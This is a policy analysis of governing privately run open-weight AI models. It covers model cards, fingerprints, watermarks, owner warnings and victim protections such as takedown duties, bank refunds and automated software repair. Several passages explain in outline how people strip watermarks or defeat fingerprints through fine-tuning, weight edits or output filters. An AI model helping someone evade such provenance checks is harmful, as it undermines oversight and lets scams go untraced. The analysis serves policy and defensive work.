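Even without new duties for deployers, better records could help investigators trace an altered model to its source. Models on Hugging Face usually come with a model card, a page describing the model and how its developers made it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use.

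The cards were weakest on lineage, the chain of earlier models that a model came from. A developer can train one model on text generated by another, which passes on some of the other model's behavior without copying its weights. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. They propose a safety card listing earlier models, sources of machine-generated training data, and safety test results.

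These percentages measure whether a card contains information, not whether that information is true. Anyone can leave a field blank or name the wrong parent model. A website could catch some false claims by comparing two models' weights, since light fine-tuning changes weights only slightly and compression mostly rounds them. This wouldn't work for a model trained only on another model's answers.

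Licences don't help much either. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models had permissive licences, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and share the models. A separate policy against misuse may conflict with such a licence and be unenforceable.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model even after someone renames it. The developer might train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, or look for patterns in its weights that later training is unlikely to erase. An investigator can ask the secret question if a company sells access to its chatbot, but would need to get hold of the laptop to test a model that someone runs privately on one.

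Even small error rates matter when a test is used to search a whole website. Suppose a test correctly identifies 95% of the copies of a dangerous model but also wrongly flags 0.1% of other models. On a site with 2 million models, 1,000 of which are copies, it would find 950 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 other models. These error rates are hypothetical, and real ones depend on the method and on how hard people try to defeat it. Further training can weaken a secret answer, and a filter in front of the model can block it.

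A fingerprint also identifies the model rather than the person using it, so if 100,000 people have the same file, even a perfect match doesn't show which of them used it. In the teacher's case, a match might help her decide which developer to sue, but only if investigators recovered or queried the model before the scammer wiped the server.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in the model's output. In one common method for text, the program uses a secret key to split the possible next words in half and slightly favours one half. The split changes with each word, so readers don't notice it. Someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half.

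In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should be favoured words, usually give or take 7. A watermarked text might have 140, which a human text would reach by chance only about once in 100 million times. But if someone rewrites three-quarters of the watermarked text, the expected count falls to 110, which nearly one human text in ten would reach by chance.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could still detect a watermark after people had paraphrased the text, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but they needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words. Most scam messages and restaurant reviews are much shorter.

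For small deployments, a more basic problem is that the user controls the program that chooses the words. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can remove a label by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how the program runs it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the EU's watermarking duties for AI-generated content apply from 2 December 2026. These duties may improve the labelling of text from hosted services, but a scammer with an open model can still generate unlabelled text.

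Watermarks on hosted services could still help a regulator estimate the harm from small deployments. If every large company watermarked its output and shared a way to detect the watermarks, researchers could subtract that output from the total. They would need the companies' logs less, which would be better for privacy. The remainder would include hosted text that people had reworded, so the result would overstate the small deployments' share.

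### Safer settings and warnings to owners

Much of the risk from exposed machines comes from owners' mistakes. Ollama keeps models private by default, but people still expose their machines, so its makers could also require a password whenever someone opens a model to the internet. This might prevent many accidents, though an owner could turn off the requirement or use another program.

Someone could scan the internet for machines that are already exposed and warn their owners. The best evidence that this helps comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in web servers that became public in 2014. Durumeric and colleagues warned the operators of some vulnerable servers and delayed the warning for others. Operators who were warned early repaired 39.5% of their vulnerable servers, while the others repaired 26.8%.

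If warnings had the same effect on the roughly 23,000 AI hosts that appeared persistently in the SentinelLABS scan, they would lead owners to secure about 2,900 more machines than they would have otherwise. That would be a good result for a few thousand emails, even though most owners who wouldn't have acted without a warning would still do nothing. The effect could be smaller for home users, who would get the warning through their internet provider and may not understand it.

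Warnings would not reach scammers who never expose a machine. But whoever runs the scan can send a warning without knowing who owns the machine or what its model writes, and a person who receives one by mistake loses only a few minutes.

### Privacy and the burden on harmless users

Broader duties could take much more work. People add roughly 200 derivatives of Qwen alone to Hugging Face each day, or about 73,000 a year. If registering and testing each one took ten hours, modifiers would spend 730,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 400 full-time jobs. If the duty applied only to the 338 or so new models a month with their safeguards removed, it would take about 41,000 hours a year, or 23 full-time jobs. These estimates leave out the time officials would need to check the results. Williams and colleagues worry that there may not be enough experts to do this well.

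A narrow duty would still affect some legitimate work. Researchers may remove a model's safeguards to study how they fail, and security teams may need a model that will discuss an attack. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights. A student adapting a model to a minority language could also weaken its safeguards by accident, since even harmless training data sometimes does this. The word "knowingly" in the test by Williams and colleagues would protect that student. Giving people a short set of free safety tests to run after fine-tuning would probably do more good than requiring them to fill in a form.

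Registration also puts privacy at risk, even if the form is short. A list of people who run private models would include lawyers protecting their clients and journalists protecting their sources, and it would be valuable to hackers. California's anonymous farm records show one way to reduce this risk, but they depend on a coalition that knows who its members are.

Most of these burdens shrink if the duty applies when someone publishes an altered model or sells its output, rather than whenever someone runs one. A publisher has already chosen to deal with the public and can affect thousands of other deployments. People who alter a model and use it only at home would have no new duty, which exempts hobbyists but also scammers who are careful not to publish the model or sell its output.

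## When is it better to protect the people who are harmed?

A scammer who alters a model at home and never publishes it still needs somebody to send money, and a bank can stop the payment without knowing which model generated the scam message. Water policy has long protected victims in a similar way, because towns that can't stop farm runoff have to clean their drinking water instead.

### Where should the next dollar go?

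The usual rule in economics is to spend the next dollar wherever it prevents the most harm, and to stop when a dollar no longer prevents a dollar's worth of harm. For this purpose, it doesn't matter who caused the harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied a similar idea by looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

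Suppose nitrate from farms does $10 million of harm a year to people who drink from a river. Farm measures costing $2.5 million would cut the nitrate by 40% and prevent $4 million of harm, so they are worth buying. A filter at the waterworks costs only $1 million and removes half of the nitrate that arrives, which prevents $5 million of harm. Once the town has the filter, the farm measures would prevent only 40% of the remaining $5 million, or $2 million, which is less than they cost.

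If the nitrate also does $5 million of harm to fisheries, which the filter doesn't protect, the farm measures would prevent $2 million of harm to drinkers and $2 million to fisheries. The town should then have both the filter and the farm measures.

### Filtering nitrate in Des Moines

Des Moines, Iowa, takes much of its drinking water from two rivers that run through farmland. Nitrate is a health risk, especially for infants, and the federal limit is 10 milligrams per litre. The local utility built a nitrate removal plant in 1991 for $4.1 million, according to the Associated Press (2017). Water flows through tanks of resin that traps the nitrate.

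The plant can treat 10 million gallons a day and costs about $16,000 a day to run at full capacity, according to Central Iowa Water Works' *What is the Nitrate Removal Facility?* It cost about $2.2 million to run in 2025, or less than $4 for each of the 600,000 people the regional system serves.

Removing nitrogen at the plant is expensive per kilogram. If the plant takes 10 milligrams out of every litre, it removes about 380 kilograms a day, at $42 a kilogram. In June 2022 the Raccoon River held about 14 milligrams per litre, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Des Moines Water Works to run nitrate removal facility* (2022). If a river like that flows at 100 cubic metres a second, farmers would have to keep about 35 tonnes of nitrogen a day out of it to bring it down to the limit. Even if they could do that for just $1 a kilogram, it would cost $35,000 a day.

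So the plant can be cheaper for the people who drink the water, even though each kilogram it removes costs 42 times as much, because it treats only the water they use. It does not reduce pollution in the river or shrink the dead zone in the Gulf.

A filter also has limited capacity. In summer 2025, both rivers and the utility's shallow groundwater source had very high nitrate levels at the same time. Central Iowa Water Works' *Water Challenges Met This Summer With Assistance From Central Iowans* describes how the region's combined treatment capacity couldn't meet demand. The plant ran for 193 days in the 2026 season, and the last restrictions on water use ended only in late July, according to Central Iowa Water Works (2026). Axios' *Des Moines metro taps backup water early amid nitrate concerns* (2026) explains that nitrate had built up in the soil during a long drought and washed out when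 the rain returned.

In 2017 the utility planned to double the plant for $15 million, but the plant still has the same eight tanks. Many smaller Iowa towns can't remove nitrate at all. Inside Climate News' *With Fertilizer Pollution on the Rise, Iowa Will Invest $100 Million* (2026) reports that the state now plans to spend $100 million on water treatment.

### When the marshes are full

Florida uses both methods in the Everglades. Farms there must reduce their phosphorus runoff, and 64,000 acres of artificial marsh then absorb much of the rest. Over 31 years, the marshes have retained 3,721 tonnes of phosphorus, 78% of what reached them, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *2026 South Florida Environmental Report*.

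Florida spent $2 billion on marshes, reservoirs and canals after a 1992 legal settlement, and in 2012 it agreed to spend another $880 million, according to The Florida Trib's *Florida on track to flunk Everglades pollution rules* (2026). Together, that is about $770 for each kilogram of phosphorus removed so far. The figure is rough because it leaves out running costs and the marshes should keep working for many more years.

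The next decision depends more on what additional money would achieve than on what past money achieved. Since May 2026, phosphorus in the water leaving each marsh may not average more than 19 parts per billion in any year, or more than 13 parts per billion in more than three years out of five. In the year to April 2025, the marshes removed 81% of the phosphorus, but the water leaving them still averaged 29 parts per billion. At that rate of removal, they would meet the limit of 13 only if the incoming water contained no more than about 68 parts per billion, less than half of what it contained that year.

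The water district is more optimistic. Its *Everglades Stormwater Treatment Areas Quarterly Performance Update* (2026) reports that four of the five marshes were at or below 19 parts per billion of phosphorus the following year, and one reached 13, though the marshes received only about 696,000 acre-feet of water that year, compared with over 1.2 million the year before. New storage basins should help. But scientists who spoke to The Florida Trib doubt that the marshes can do much better, since they have removed around 80% of the phosphorus for decades.

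Florida could buy more land for marshes or do more to reduce pollution at the farms. In 2010 the district paid $194 million for 26,800 acres, or about $7,200 an acre before any construction. The farms as a group already cut far more phosphorus than the law requires, but The Florida Trib cites a 2025 Everglades Foundation study that identified 55 "high-risk" farms, with phosphorus concentrations of up to 269 parts per billion. Officials can inspect 55 farms, so additional money would probably do more good there than in another marsh.

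### Do the victims have to pay?

An obvious objection to protecting the people who are harmed is that they, or taxpayers, can end up paying for pollution that others caused. Iowa Public Radio reports that the Des Moines utility charges its customers for removing nitrate that farmers put in the river. Friends of the Everglades (2026), a campaign group, complains that taxpayers have borne an "immense cost" for cleaning up after the sugarcane industry.

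But the government can decide who pays separately from where to treat the water. For example, a fertiliser tax could pay for the Des Moines plant. Florida already does something like this with its farm tax. A property tax across a much larger area also helps pay for the marshes, at up to $10 per $100,000 of taxable value (Florida Statutes, *Everglades improvement and management*, 2019).

Farmers contribute only about $10 million a year, though, at $25 an acre on 400,000 acres, and the rate is due to fall in steps to $10 an acre by 2036. Unlike a flat tax per acre, a tax on fertiliser would also give farmers a reason to pollute less, even if the government spent all the revenue on filters.

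### Removing sexual deepfakes

For sexual deepfakes, the closest thing to a filter is requiring websites to take the images down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to give victims a way to request removal. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this requirement. Platforms must remove the image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

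The duty covers websites, apps and online services that host user content. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. A victim doesn't have to know who made the image or with what model, so the duty works equally well whether the image came from a small deployment or a commercial service.

The first criminal case had the same advantage, because it made no difference which model the defendant had used. James Strahler, an Ohio man who had harassed several women with real and AI-generated images, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026 for crimes that included publishing the images (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His phone had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 models on it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking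 exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*), but prosecutors could charge him for publishing the images whichever one he had used. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of how courts will punish deepfakes alone.

There is less evidence about the platforms. The FTC wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline. It then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The warning advised the sites to comply but was not a formal finding that any of them had broken the law. The letters don't show how many images were removed, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to publish those numbers.

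An experiment run before the removal duty began suggests that a legal deadline could matter a lot, because X was evidently able to remove AI-generated nudes quickly when it had a legal reason to. Researchers posted 50 of these images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under the site's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day and none of the others in three weeks. The University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* describes the study.

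Faster removal can harm people who post lawful images. Techdirt objects that the Act requires no appeal process and doesn't penalise bad-faith requests. A politician could use the Act to remove an embarrassing but genuine photograph, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may simply delete it.

Other sites ignore the law, or their posts disappear too quickly for it to help. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one website that seems to honour no removal requests. Posts on the message board 4chan disappear within days, often before a request could take effect, but other users may have saved the images by then. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that platforms can disrupt the people who make deepfakes, but that companies need to coordinate to do so. It also quotes a 4chan user telling others that celebrity deepfakes were still legal in Britain.

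A removal duty can't help with images that never reach a platform, such as those Strahler sent directly to victims by text message. Private possession is even harder to police. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they show no real child.

Victims who get no help elsewhere may turn to companies that sell it. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted a company that offered to help victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC (2026) accuses the company of misleading victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Even an honest company, or a platform that acts within an hour, can't make classmates forget a picture they have already seen.

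### Stopping the payment

Fraud is easier to undo, because a bank can return money. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for customers who open accounts to collect stolen money. It can do this whether a person or a model wrote the scam.

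Victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases during the rule's first three months, according to Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. The retired teacher who lost $40,000 would probably have recovered nearly all of it under this rule. American law generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a customer didn't authorise, but not ones that a scammer talked the customer into making.

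It is less clear that the rule prevents fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8% fewer cases of this kind in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. Refunds may have moved the cost from victims to banks without reducing the total. Fraudsters can also ask for payment in cryptocurrency or by transfer abroad, which the rule doesn't cover.

In the same month, British banks also gained the power to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they contact the customer. Because the two changes came together, the effect of the delay is hard to measure separately, but a simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile.

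Suppose a bank delays 10,000 payments, of which 500 are frauds worth $2,000 each, and half of the fraud victims change their minds during the delay. This saves them $500,000. If waiting costs each of the 9,500 honest customers $20, the total cost is $190,000, so the delay saves more than it costs. If only 100 of the payments are frauds, the delay saves $100,000 and costs $198,000. Banks therefore need to be fairly good at identifying suspicious payments before they start delaying them.

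Checks on who is sending a message can work even earlier. In 2022 Singapore set up a registry of organisations allowed to send text messages under a name, such as a bank's. Its communications regulator reported 64% fewer scams by text message in the second quarter of 2022 than in the last quarter of 2021. But the police recorded 47% more scams of all kinds in 2023 than in 2022, so fraudsters still found plenty of channels that the registry didn't protect.

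### Repairing software before an attack

Protection has an unusual advantage against cyberattacks, because a software fix is as easy to copy as a model's weights. Once someone fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the new version is protected against attacks on that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that do this automatically. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the teams agreed to release their systems for anyone to use.

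In July 2025, Google reported that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones, and that attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to use it. That October, it reported that another system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in six months, with people checking each one. These results are encouraging, but the number of repairs doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, because a repair prevents harm only if somebody would otherwise have exploited the flaw.

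Defenders also have a head start. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. That would give a company with a stronger closed model about half a year to look for flaws before attackers can use a comparable model privately. The head start is shorter if criminals get access to the closed model too. Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

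Finding software flaws may soon be easier than getting the repairs installed. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 English hospital and health trusts, and the health service estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Every infected organisation was running an out-of-date or unsupported version of Windows.

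A large bank has staff to install security fixes the same day, but a village clinic may depend on a scanner whose maker went out of business years ago. Telling the clinic about the scanner's flaws wouldn't help much unless someone also paid for a new one or disconnected the old one from the internet. Fixing the flaws also can't make patients' records private again once an attacker has published them.
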